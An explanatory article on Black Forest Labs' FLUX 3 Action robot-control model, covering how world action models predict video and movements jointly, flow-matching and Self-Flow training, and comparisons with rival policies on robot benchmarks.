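# FLUX 3 Action, Black Forest Labs' 7B open-weights world action model

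## What is FLUX 3 Action?

FLUX 3 Action is an AI model that controls robots. Black Forest Labs (BFL), a German company known mainly for image generators, released it in September 2026 for anyone to download. The model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes in images from a robot's cameras, the current position of the robot's body, and an instruction in ordinary language. It then predicts both a short video of what the cameras will probably record next and the movements the robot should make during that time.

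Robot learning traditionally meant training a separate model for each robot, task and environment, on far less data than language models get, as Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. Over the past four years, researchers have increasingly started with a large network already trained on internet data and taught it to output movements. The first of these networks had been trained on images and text. FLUX 3 Action belongs to a newer line of work that starts with a video generator, on the reasoning that a network able to predict how a scene will look in two seconds must already have learned a good deal about how objects move.

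### Who released it, and when

BFL has about 100 people in Freiburg and San Francisco. Its founders helped develop latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion, two milestones in AI image generation. Since 2024 the company has made the FLUX image models, which power features in products such as Adobe Photoshop. NVIDIA, one of BFL's investors, also makes the robot model that FLUX 3 Action competes with most directly and the benchmark BFL uses to compare the two.

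On 23 July 2026 Black Forest Labs (2026) announced FLUX 3, a family of models built on one network that learns from images, video and audio together. Developers could apply for early access to two of the models, FLUX 3 Video and FLUX 3 Action, but could not download either one, according to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX 3*. The company promised open versions later that year.

Black Forest Labs released the open version of the robot model two months later, publishing the weights and code with a technical report, *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), dated 22 September. An open image generator, FLUX 3 Image Klein, followed on 15 October, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *8GB 显存即可运行*.

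"Open weights" means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. FLUX 3 Action's licence, however, allows only non-commercial use, according to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a MarkTechPost article. A local copy is still particularly useful in robotics. In its July announcement, Black Forest Labs argued that running a model on site keeps delays short, which matters when a moving robot arm needs its next command, and that open weights let teams adapt the model to their own data.

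### From an instruction to a movement

Researchers call a model of this kind a policy: it turns what a robot senses, plus an instruction, into movement commands. Kadam and Parsa write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here the policy's input at time $t$, $o_t$, consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the state of the robot's body, $q_t$. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, a sequence of $H$ movement commands that the policy predicts in one call.

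Suppose a robot arm is at a table with some cups and a bin on it, and someone types "put the small red cup in the bin". The model receives this instruction, camera images of the table and the gripper (the hand at the end of the arm), and sensor readings of the arm's current pose and how far the gripper is open. These inputs don't include the cup's coordinates or a label marking which part of an image shows a cup. The model has to match "small" and "red" to the right object in the same computation that produces the movement.

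The output is a list of numbers. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the report on a competing model, describes a typical encoding. For a robot arm, each action includes the change in position and orientation of the arm's end since the previous moment, plus a value for how far the gripper is open. Other policies use other encodings, such as joint angles. For the red cup, the first chunk might bring the open gripper down towards the cup. Later chunks would close the gripper, lift the cup, carry it over the bin and let go.

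FLUX 3 Action predicts 2.13 seconds of motion, called a chunk, per call, so a task like this one takes several calls. The robot carries out all or part of a chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts again from them. If the cup slips out of the gripper, the next pictures show it lying on the table, and the robot can go back for it in the next chunk. Small errors build up less when the model predicts in chunks than when it chooses every tiny movement separately, and Kadam and Parsa describe chunking as standard in recent models for handling objects. However, the pictures the robot is acting on get older as it carries out each chunk.

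A rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish, such as putting a cup in a bin. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed, and researchers usually quote it when they compare policies.

So far this describes any modern policy. FLUX 3 Action also predicts the video that goes with the chunk: the gripper closing on the cup, the cup rising from the table. Only the actions go to the motors. In the notation of *EVO-WAM* (2026), a paper on models of this type, the output is a pair,

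$$(\hat{V}_k, \hat{A}_k) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_k, \ell)$$

where $\hat{V}_k$ is the predicted video for chunk number $k$, $\hat{A}_k$ is the action chunk, $h_k$ holds the camera images and the robot's state, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws both from one probability distribution. Video and movements therefore ought to belong to the same predicted future: the video depicts what should happen, and the actions are meant to bring it about.

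A policy also has to fit a particular robot body, or embodiment, including its joints, gripper and camera positions. A command that closes one robot's fingers may not work on a robot that picks things up by suction. BFL therefore builds the policy in stages. It starts with FLUX 3 as the backbone (the large pretrained network from which a developer makes a specialised model), trains it jointly on video and actions, and then finetunes it, which is a last round of training for the target robot. In BFL's headline benchmark results, the target is a simulated Franka arm in the DROID set-up. DROID is a public dataset of demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm by remote control, and the name also refers to the standard arm, gripper and cameras they used.

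### VLAs, WAMs and the two main rivals

Most robot policies that start from a pretrained backbone fall into two families, which differ in what the backbone was trained on. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network trained on images and text and adds a part that outputs actions. A world action model (WAM) starts from a pretrained video generator and models future video and actions jointly, as *VLANeXt Family* (2026) describes. *LaLa-World* (2026) illustrates the difference with a person who wants to move a cup. The person can imagine the cup's path and final position as well as the hand's movement, whereas a typical VLA predicts only the movement. The two families overlap, since Kadam and Parsa list several VLAs that predict future images or compressed versions of them. According to Black Forest Labs, developers before FLUX 3 Action had to choose between open WAMs, which succeeded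 more often, and VLAs, which needed much less computing.

BFL makes that case with two models that recur in most comparisons with FLUX 3 Action. One is Cosmos 3 Nano, a 16-billion-parameter WAM from NVIDIA. NVIDIA designed the Cosmos 3 family as a general-purpose backbone, so the same network can answer questions about images, generate video with sound or control a robot, depending on its input and the requested output. For robot arms, NVIDIA trained Nano further on DROID and released the result as a separate policy. That policy, not the general model, appears in the robot benchmarks, where it was the best open entry before FLUX 3 Action.

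The other rival, π0.5, is a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters from Physical Intelligence. Kadam and Parsa describe it as a single network that predicts a subtask in words before it predicts any actions. For the cup, the subtask might be "pick up the red cup". BFL calls π0.5 the strongest open VLA. It predicts 1.0 second of motion per call, a little under half of what FLUX 3 Action covers. FLUX 3 Action has roughly twice as many parameters as π0.5 and less than half as many as Cosmos 3 Nano.

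FLUX 3 Action can be confused with FLUX-mimic, which shares the FLUX name and the same backbone. Black Forest Labs (BFL) and the company mimic robotics presented FLUX-mimic in July, on the same day as FLUX 3. BFL's launch post, *FLUX 3* (2026), describes two routes from video to robot control. BFL can build action prediction directly into the FLUX 3 network, or use the video network as a foundation for a specialised action model. FLUX-mimic takes the second route, using a small decoder to turn the video network's internal features into actions (*FLUX 3 x mimic*). FLUX 3 Action generates video and actions jointly. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial for roboticists, counts both designs as world action models. Some of the most striking July claims, including the trials at Audi and the figure of 30 minutes of robot data for learning a new task, are about FLUX-mimic,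 not the model that people can now download.

### The three checkpoints

BFL released FLUX 3 Action as three checkpoints, or saved sets of trained parameters. All three predict video and actions together, but they need different amounts of computation.

The reason is that FLUX 3 Action, like most current image and video generators, starts from random noise and turns it into a finished result over a series of sampling steps, each of which requires a pass through the whole network. Guidance, a common technique that pulls the output closer to the instruction, requires two passes per step. The wait is tolerable for someone generating a picture, but a robot in the middle of a grasp has to stand still or carry on with old commands until new ones arrive.

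The base checkpoint is the model before distillation, and it serves as the reference for the other two. Distillation here means training a model to produce much the same output with less computation. The guidance-distilled checkpoint needs one pass per step instead of the two that guidance requires. According to Le Fil IA, this makes it nearly twice as fast as the base, with a slightly higher success rate. BFL recommends it when finishing the task matters more than the delay on each call.

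The step-distilled checkpoint produces the entire output in a single sampling step. This makes it faster, but its success rate is about four percentage points lower. It is intended for robots and hardware on which computing time is the tighter limit.

### What Black Forest Labs claims for it

Black Forest Labs (BFL)'s main claim is that FLUX 3 Action has the highest success rate on the leaderboard of RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model. Its success rate is just under 43%. BFL also claims that the model runs up to 3.95 times as fast as Cosmos 3 Nano. For the step-distilled checkpoint, BFL reports a higher RoboLab score than any other developer's open policy, and less computing time per second of robot motion than π0.5. BFL notes that this speed advantage does not apply to the wait on each call.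 Part of the advantage comes from predicting a longer stretch of motion per call.

BFL claims that training on video, images and audio lets the model generalise more widely than training on action demonstrations alone. It reports that a hybrid system, in which a large reasoning model plans and FLUX 3 Action controls the arm, can achieve up to 53.64% more success per dollar. It also argues that action prediction carries over to digital environments, and uses games to test navigation there.

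Most of these figures are BFL's own measurements, but an outside company, Positronic Robotics, also ran a blind test on a real robot arm. According to Le Fil IA, FLUX 3 Action finished far ahead of π0.5 but beat Cosmos 3 Nano by only one success in 30 attempts, which is too small a difference to rank the two.

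## How does predicting video help a robot choose its movements?

FLUX 3 Action turns random noise into a short video and a list of movement commands. Recent video generators and many robot policies learn to turn noise into their outputs through flow matching, a training method that works the same way for any list of numbers. One network can therefore learn from pictures and movements together.

### Flow matching

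Take one training example, $y$, such as the commands that a robot arm received while a person steered it. The training program draws an equally long list of random numbers, $\epsilon$, from a bell curve. It then picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean example, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. In between, it moves along a straight line from one to the other at a constant velocity, $\epsilon - y$. The network has to predict this velocity from the mixture, the time, the robot's current observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the loss, the error that training reduces, as the average squared gap between the true velocity and the predicted one:

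$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| (\epsilon - y) - f_\theta(y_t, t, o, \ell) \big\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples, random draws and times. The network receives the clean example and the noise only as a mixture, and the observation and instruction help it separate the two. For example, if the camera shows the red cup on the left, a movement partly obscured by noise is more likely to be a reach to the left.

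After training, there is no clean example to start from. The program draws pure noise at $t=1$, asks the network for the velocity, and takes a small step of size $\Delta$ in the opposite direction:

$$y_{t-\Delta} = y_t - \Delta\, f_\theta(y_t, t, o, \ell)$$

It repeats this until $t=0$. Yuan and colleagues use ten steps.

If the network always predicted the exact velocity, a single step would be enough, since $\epsilon - (\epsilon - y) = y$. However, *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) shows that pure noise is compatible with every clean example, so the network's best prediction points to their average. Suppose a robot can pass a vase on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), and the training data contain both equally often. Starting from a random value of 0.4, one full step lands on 0, where the robot hits the vase. Two half-steps reach about 0.38, and many small steps end at +1. Each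 small step moves the value slightly towards one route, which makes that route more probable at the next prediction. A negative starting value would have led to the left, so the random start determines which of the valid movements the robot makes.

A network that predicts the movement directly, without any noise, can produce the same error as the single step. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, note that this kind of training merges several valid actions into one compromise, whereas flow matching preserves the alternatives but requires more computation.

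### One loss for video and actions

A video has far more numbers than an action chunk, so video generators rarely work directly on pixels. A separate encoder compresses the frames into smaller arrays called latents, and the network learns to remove noise from these latents. A decoder can turn latents back into pictures.

For a joint model, the training program adds noise to the video latents $z$ and the actions $a$, and the network predicts both velocities. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, train NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero this way. They count time in the opposite direction, but with $t=0$ as clean data and without a weighting factor, their loss for one chunk is

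$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| u_\theta\big([z_t, a_t];\, \mathcal{C}, \ell, q, t\big) - \big([\epsilon_z, \epsilon_a] - [z, a]\big) \right\|^2\right]$$

where $u_\theta$ is the network, $\mathcal{C}$ holds the earlier chunks, $\ell$ is the instruction and $q$ is the state of the robot's body. DreamZero uses the same noise level for video and actions, which Ye and colleagues found speeds up early training. Other models set the two levels separately. Yuan and colleagues also keep the two losses apart and add them, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{vid}}$, so that they can choose how much the video counts.

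The model can match its actions to the video through attention, which lets each part of a network's input use information from the other parts. A shared loss alone would not make them match. At every sampling step, the model can use the half-finished video to refine the half-finished actions. If the video is beginning to show the gripper approaching from the left, the model can generate actions for the same approach.

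Ye and colleagues also explain why this might make learning easier. They split the joint prediction into two factors:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \ell, q) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}, \ell, q)\; p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video}, q)$$

The first factor is ordinary video prediction, which the backbone has already learned from internet video. The second is inverse dynamics, working out the movement that leads from one picture to the next. If the video shows the gripper moving five centimetres to the left, the required command hardly depends on the task. The scarce robot data is therefore needed mainly for learning the link between pictures and commands. DreamZero learns both factors in one network and computes them together.

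### One control cycle

DreamZero's published procedure shows how such a model runs on a robot. The encoder compresses the current camera images, and the network stores its intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the same images again at every step. The program then generates random noise for one chunk of video and one chunk of actions, and the network turns both into predictions over several steps. The program smooths the actions and sends them to the robot's motion controller. On a two-armed robot, an action chunk has 48 commands at 30 per second, or 1.6 seconds of motion.

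The program then replaces the predicted video with the real camera images. This prevents small errors from growing from one clip to the next, a common problem when a video model continues from its own output. DreamZero can use about 6.6 seconds of past images.

The robot carries out one chunk while the computer works on the next, so it has to stop only if the next chunk is late. A first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to compute each 1.6-second chunk. Ye and colleagues reduced this to about 0.15 seconds with faster hardware, better software and fewer sampling steps.

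Zhang and Deng describe the drawback of this arrangement as blindness during the chunk. If someone bumps the arm, the policy does not respond until it gets a new observation. Until then, the low-level motor controller holds the arm to the commanded positions, even if they no longer make sense. The policy also produces the next chunk from a slightly outdated picture, so its first movements may not join smoothly onto the last ones. FLUX 3 Action's longer chunks give the computer more time to prepare the next one, but a robot that carries out a whole chunk goes longer without a correction.

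### Four ways to connect video and actions

Some world action models work differently from DreamZero. *From World Models to World Action Models* distinguishes four designs by how the predicted future influences the action.

**Imagine, then execute.** A video model first generates the future frames, $\hat{V}$, and a second model infers the actions, $\hat{A}$, that would produce them:

$$\hat{V} \sim p(V \mid o, \ell), \qquad \hat{A} \sim q(A \mid o, \hat{V})$$

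Developers can train the first model on ordinary video and the second on robot data, and they can watch the predicted video to see the system's plan. However, any mistake in the video carries over to the second model. FLUX 3 Action predicts video and actions jointly, according to Black Forest Labs, so some press coverage is wrong to describe it as a two-model system of this kind.

The second model can also condition on the video network's internal features without waiting for finished frames, as FLUX-mimic does. This saves computation, but developers can no longer check the plan by watching a video. They also can't easily tell whether the features describe the future or only reflect patterns in the training tasks.

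**FLUX 3 Action and DreamZero generate video and actions jointly**, drawing both from a single distribution. Because the network learns them together, the video and actions are more likely to agree. However, the network has to be good at two very different tasks, and training it requires robot recordings that include the commands.

One approach uses video prediction only during training. The network learns to predict video, which may improve its internal representation of the scene, but on the robot it predicts only actions. This takes much less computation than also generating video, but the network has no explicit prediction of the future to guide its actions. Better video prediction during training also doesn't guarantee better movements.

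### The case for starting from video

Image-text training can teach a network what a shoelace is, but not how one moves when somebody pulls on it. Kadam and Parsa cite the argument that a VLA's only training signal about physics comes from robot actions. Ye and colleagues give the example of an earlier VLA that could move a cola can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it had learned from web data to recognise her and from robot data to move objects. Untying a shoelace would require a movement it had not been trained on. A video model's training data probably includes many examples of laces, cloth and doors moving.

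To test this, Ye and colleagues collected about 500 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations on a two-armed AgiBot robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They trained DreamZero and two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on this data. They used two versions of each VLA, one with no earlier robot training and one that had already learned from thousands of hours of data from other robots. They tested the models in new surroundings with new objects, and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks.

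On ten kinds of task from the training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2% progress, compared with 27.4% for the best VLA. On ten tasks that were not in the data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. VLAs without earlier robot training made almost no progress in either test. On simple tasks, they sometimes reached towards the right object but failed to handle it accurately.

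Ye and colleagues also trained DreamZero on the public DROID data and tested it on a single Franka arm. It completed 9 of 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks (22.5%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) for GR00T and 3 of 40 (7.5%) for π0.5. DreamZero's lead is consistent with the larger experiment, but 40 attempts per model are too few to say much about the size of that lead.

Two further results support the argument more directly. When the team added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, without any robot commands, DreamZero's average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4%. Both higher figures have a large uncertainty of roughly ten points, but an ordinary VLA has no direct way to learn from such recordings. In a comparison of backbone sizes, a 14-billion-parameter DreamZero reached 50% on simple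 tasks and a 5-billion-parameter version reached 21%, partly because the smaller model generated more impossible futures and then acted on them.

VLAs of similar sizes scored zero in that comparison, but they had no earlier robot training. The result mainly shows how hard it is to learn movement from 500 hours of varied robot data when the backbone was trained only on images and text. A video backbone can reduce the need for robot data, but WAMs don't always outperform VLAs, many of which learn from far more robot data than the ones tested here. On the RoboLab leaderboard that Black Forest Labs reproduces, the VLA π0.5 scores 28.0%, ahead of DreamZero at 25.7%, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

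Video also lacks much of the information a robot needs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that recordings of human hands contain no robot commands and cannot fully reveal forces or contact. For example, a hand holding an egg can look the same whether it is gripping gently or pressing almost hard enough to break the shell.

### Does the robot need the video while it acts?

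DreamZero learns by predicting video during training, and it also uses predicted video to choose each movement. Yuan and colleagues built Fast-WAM to separate these two uses. It combines a 5-billion-parameter video model with a 1-billion-parameter action network. During training, the video model learns to predict future frames, but the action network has no access to them. When the robot acts, the video model processes only the current picture, once, and the action network produces the movement.

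The team compared Fast-WAM with versions that generate video when acting, and with one trained without video prediction. LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 for two-armed robots. The figures are success rates.

| Version | Generates video when acting | RoboTwin 2.0 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint generation | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
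| No video training | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Leaving out video generation made little difference, but leaving out video training lowered scores by about four points on LIBERO and eight on RoboTwin. The gap was wider when a real robot folded towels. Without video training, the policy succeeded in only 10% of attempts, far below the three other versions. Fast-WAM was also much faster than the video-first version, taking 190 milliseconds per call compared with 810. However, a π0.5 with earlier robot training folded towels more successfully and faster than every version in the Fast-WAM family.

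On RoboTwin, joint generation fell far behind Fast-WAM at opening a microwave, pressing a stapler and placing a can in a basket, but was about one point ahead on the other 47 tasks. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer either design on success rate alone. It also tested the policies on the same tasks they had learned from thousands of demonstrations.

In a harder test, Kapoor and colleagues trained Fast-WAM and a video-first policy on DROID, using the same video backbone and the same size of action network, and then tried both in unfamiliar surroundings. Across three simulated tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of attempts and the video-first policy in 96.7%. On three real tasks, the figures were 13.3% and 80.0%. When a real robot had to put three blocks in a bowl, Fast-WAM usually put in at least one but never all three. It also sometimes picked up objects unrelated to the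 instruction.

This wide gap calls for some caution because Kapoor and colleagues trained the rival method themselves and used only six tasks. They found a much smaller gap on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, where the video-first policy scored 51.6% and Fast-WAM scored 44.5% when the video and action parts of each were trained together. On the unaltered tasks, the two were only a point apart, similar to what Yuan and colleagues had found. Both studies can be right if a predicted future matters mainly in new situations. But Kapoor and colleagues did not test joint generation, so their results are only indirect evidence for FLUX 3 Action's design.

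Kapoor and colleagues' own model, iWAM, never generates a finished video, which suggests that the policy needs only the video network's internal features. They train the video network to go from noise to a future in one step, and also to go from a future back to noise. During training, they convert the recorded future to its matching noise, pass this noise through the network once, and give the resulting internal features to the action network. On the robot, the program draws new noise and again makes a single pass. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of attempts in the same simulated tasks, and a variant reached 85.0% on the real ones.

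In the vase example, the robot could go left or right based on the current picture, and Fast-WAM's video features do not determine which. In iWAM, the random start selects one future, and the features describe that future well enough to guide the action, even if the frames are left unfinished. DreamZero's results also suggest that a robot can act on unfinished frames. Cutting its sampling steps from four to one reduced its progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%, but a single step achieved 74% after Ye and colleagues trained it to predict clean actions while the video was still mostly noise.

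Predicting the robot's own motion can also help. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot's policy to predict where the body will end up, along with the commands. The body may not end up where the commands direct it, because the robot also has to keep its balance. Neither this policy nor Fast-WAM generates video when it acts, but this one succeeded in 70.6% of attempts at a candy-picking task, compared with 43.3% for Fast-WAM.

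In *ImageWAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether the backbone has to be a video model. They start from an image editor, a model that changes a picture according to an instruction. Their main experiments use FLUX.2 4B, an earlier model from Black Forest Labs. A robot instruction such as "Put the bowl on the stove" is similar to an editing request, and the editor already links the words to the part of the picture that should change. During training, ImageWAM predicts only the frame at the end of each chunk. On the robot, it runs one editing step and passes the internal features to an action network, without finishing the picture.

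ImageWAM scored 93.4% on RoboTwin, slightly more than Fast-WAM. Its lead was much larger on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera position, lighting and background. There it scored 83.1%, against 51.5% for Fast-WAM. On four real tasks with a two-armed robot, ImageWAM scored 84.5%, Fast-WAM 79.0% and π0.5 72.3%. A call to ImageWAM took 263 milliseconds, compared with 302 for Fast-WAM and 1,081 for a policy that generated the video first.

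These results weaken the claim that a robot policy has to learn from video. An image editor, trained only on before-and-after images, can apparently supply much of the same knowledge. However, Zhang and colleagues did not run Fast-WAM's video-generating versions on LIBERO-Plus, where the advantage was largest. The choice of editor also mattered, since two others scored only about 71% on that benchmark.

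Black Forest Labs, by contrast, argues that limiting the exchange between video and actions changes what a WAM can do, so it has tried to reduce the computation needed for joint generation instead. The experiments partly support this argument. They suggest that a policy benefits from a specific future in new situations, but they don't show that the future has to be a complete video.

### Realistic video and correct physics

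A predicted future can help a robot only if it could happen, and generated robot videos often show events that couldn't. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) lists typical errors: robot arms change shape, objects gradually turn into something else, and things stick to a gripper that never touched them. In *RoboProbe* (2026), two people checked each of 761 videos from five generators, including Cosmos 3 Nano, for violations of physics. In 95 of the videos, about one in eight, a different robot arm or a human hand carried out the task.

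A video can look good and still be a poor guide for a robot's movements. *Dream.exe* (2026) collected human ratings of generated videos and tested whether a robot could carry out the movements in them. Google's Veo 3.1 received the best ratings for following the task, but only 3.3% of its attempts succeeded at the benchmark's first level. SeedDance 2.0's videos looked worse, but its success rate was 15.1%. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) also reports that plausible videos do not always produce movements that work for a robot, although further training on robot recordings reduced the problem.

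These tests convert a finished video into movements, so they apply most directly to the imagine-then-execute design. Joint models can also fail because of bad video predictions. Ye and colleagues traced most of DreamZero's failures to errors in the predicted video, which the robot then carried out accurately. They find this encouraging because a better video model should then produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which objects in the predicted video became distorted and the robot failed the task.

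*RobotAPO* (2026) provides some evidence that predicting video with more accurate physics leads to better movements. It trained a video model to prefer physically correct futures over incorrect ones, then used the same separate program to extract movements from every model's videos. Success on a real pick-and-place task rose from 33.3% to 64.7%, or 33 of 51 attempts. A 14-billion-parameter model from another team came within one success of that score, so this training is not the only way to get similar results.

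## How was FLUX 3 Action trained?

Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 Action in three stages, starting with the most plentiful kind of data. Recordings of robots are scarce compared with ordinary video, and recordings of any one type of robot are scarcer still. Pretraining on video, images and audio produced the FLUX 3 backbone. Midtraining then taught the backbone to predict actions along with video, using recordings from games, human hands and many robots. Finally, finetuning adapted the model to a single robot.

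### Pretraining on video, images and audio

Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on tens of millions of hours of general video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects. DreamZero's demonstrations total only 500 hours, but they include the robot's commands.

Video prediction accounted for more than 95% of the compute. Sound required little because it makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video. Tokens are the small pieces into which a network divides its input, such as a patch of a frame or a fraction of a second of sound. BFL's 95% figure refers to compute, although Le Fil IA reports it as video's share of the tokens.

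In July, Black Forest Labs argued that pictures, video and sound are partial records of the same events, so each can correct what the network learns from the others. For example, the sound of an impact has to match the collision on screen.

BFL had some evidence for this from smaller models. In *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of networks to generate video with matching sound. One group had already been trained on images, video and audio, and the other on video alone. The first group produced better video, although both had trained on the same amount of video. However, the first group had also trained on images and audio, and its audio layers were already trained, so its advantage may come partly from the extra training. Chefer and colleagues did not make the same comparison for robot control.

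### Self-Flow, step by step

The same paper introduced Self-Flow, a modified form of flow matching that BFL later scaled up for FLUX 3.

Plain flow matching adds the same amount of noise to every part of a picture. The network can often remove the noise from one patch by using the patches around it. For example, a patch surrounded by red is probably red, so the network can lower its loss without representing the red patches as a cup. Chefer and colleagues argue that plain flow matching does little to make a network learn what the objects in a scene are, even though knowing this would help it generate better pictures.

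A common remedy is to train the generator with help from another network. REPA, the best-known version, rewards the generator for developing internal features similar to those of DINOv2, an encoder trained to recognise similar images. This works well for images, but when Chefer and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with larger and more capable encoders, the generated images got worse. Training with V-JEPA 2, an encoder made for video, produced worse videos than training without an encoder.

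Self-Flow takes the extra training signal from the network itself. One training step works as follows:

1. The training program draws two noise levels, $t$ and $s$, where plain flow matching draws only one.
2. It picks a random set of tokens, $M$, and gives them noise level $s$. All other tokens get level $t$. For video, $M$ contains about 10% of the tokens.
3. The network, in the role of "student", receives this unevenly noisy example and predicts the velocity for every token, as in plain flow matching.
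4. A "teacher" network receives the same example with every token at the lower of the two noise levels.
5. The student also has to predict the teacher's internal features from its own, noisier version.

For token number $i$, the student's input is

$$y_\tau^i = (1-\tau^i)\,y^i + \tau^i\epsilon^i, \qquad \tau^i = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } i \in M \\ t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the whole loss is

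$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\cos\!\big(h_\theta(y_\tau),\; g_{\theta'}(y_{\min(t,s)})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is the usual flow-matching loss, and $h_\theta$ is the student's prediction of the teacher's features, $g_{\theta'}$. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a better match lowers the loss. The factor $\gamma$, which Chefer and colleagues set to 0.8, determines how much the match counts.

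Suppose the handle of the red cup gets a lot of noise and the rest of the cup only a little. The handle is fairly clear in the teacher's input but not in the student's, so the student has to use the rest of the cup, not just the nearest patches, to infer that the noisy patches are probably a handle.

The teacher needs no separate training because its parameters are a running average of the student's. At each step, they move 0.01% of the way towards the student's current values. The student uses a layer at about 30% of its depth to predict the teacher's features at about 70%. Deeper layers tend to represent more of a picture's meaning, so this encourages the student to represent that meaning in earlier layers.

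When the model generates a picture, every token starts with the same amount of noise and loses it at the same rate. A network trained mostly on pictures with some tokens completely hidden is badly prepared for this. Giving every token its own random noise level causes a similar problem. In Chefer and colleagues' tests, both alternatives produced worse images than plain flow matching, while two noise levels produced slightly better ones, even without the teacher.

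### What Self-Flow improved

Chefer and colleagues compared the methods on networks of about 625 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of FLUX 3 Action. The scores below measure how far the statistics of generated examples are from those of real ones. Lower is better, and the scales differ from row to row.

| Generated from text | Plain flow matching | Best external encoder tested | Self-Flow |
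|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.61 |
| Video | 50.95 | 49.59 | 47.81 |
| Audio | 148.87 | 148.88 | 145.65 |

Self-Flow reduced the error by about 12% for images, 6% for video and 2% for audio compared with plain flow matching. When one network learned all three, Self-Flow improved every score, regardless of which kind of data the team weighted most heavily. Most of the benefit came from predicting the teacher's features. In a separate test on images, removing this prediction from the loss raised the error by more than four points, while removing the uneven noise raised it by just over one.

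For text-to-image models, Self-Flow's advantage over REPA grew as the team increased model size from 290 million to 1 billion parameters. A Self-Flow model with 625 million parameters beat a REPA model with 1 billion. Each training step requires more computation because of the extra pass through the teacher, but the network needs fewer steps to reach the same quality.

The paper also describes an early, small version of what became FLUX 3 Action. Chefer and colleagues took two of their networks, one trained with Self-Flow and one with plain flow matching, gave each new input and output layers for actions, and finetuned both on 73,500 recordings from RT-1, a robot dataset from Google. Each network predicted 49 frames of video and six actions from one camera image and an instruction. A simulated robot carried out all six actions, and the network then predicted again from the new image.

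After 30,000 training steps, the Self-Flow network was ahead on all four groups of tasks, and the other network had failed every attempt to open a drawer and put something inside. After 100,000 steps, the two were about equal at picking up a can and at opening or closing a drawer, but Self-Flow was still ahead at placing one object near another and at putting something in a drawer after opening it. Its advantage matters most on these two harder tasks, but the team tested each saved version of a network only 20 times on the first and 14 times on the second.

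Black Forest Labs' July post on FLUX-mimic reports that Self-Flow reached a given success rate in half the training steps a comparison network needed. Both networks had access to the same 73,500 recordings, so the experiment measured how quickly they learned from a fixed collection. It didn't test how well they would learn from fewer recordings, so it doesn't quite support the post's conclusion that a robot needs less data to learn the same skill.

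### Adding actions to a video network

Training a network on a new task can make it worse at tasks it has already learned. That would be a serious problem for a policy that relies on its video predictions to choose movements. To check for this, Black Forest Labs added action prediction to a large training run of the FLUX 3 backbone and asked people to rate the videos the backbone generated.

The ratings first fell by up to 10%, both for videos made from text and for those made from a starting image. After 3,500 training steps they had recovered, and the model could now also predict actions. BFL had expected a brief disturbance while the network learned how the new numbers relate to what it already represents.

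The experiment supports BFL's decision to use one backbone for both video and robot control. However, BFL compared the ratings only with the model's earlier ones. A copy trained on video alone for the same 3,500 steps might have improved, which would mean that adding actions held back video quality. The ratings also cover only general video, so they don't show whether the predicted actions would work on a robot or whether learning actions made the videos more physically accurate.

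### Midtraining on games, hands and robots

Midtraining turned the backbone into a robot policy that could still predict video. According to Le Fil IA, BFL kept using some of the pretraining data and added video with matching actions from video games, human hands, handheld grippers and remote-controlled robots. The robot recordings cover fourteen embodiments. Reusing some of the old data is a common way to stop a network from losing earlier skills.

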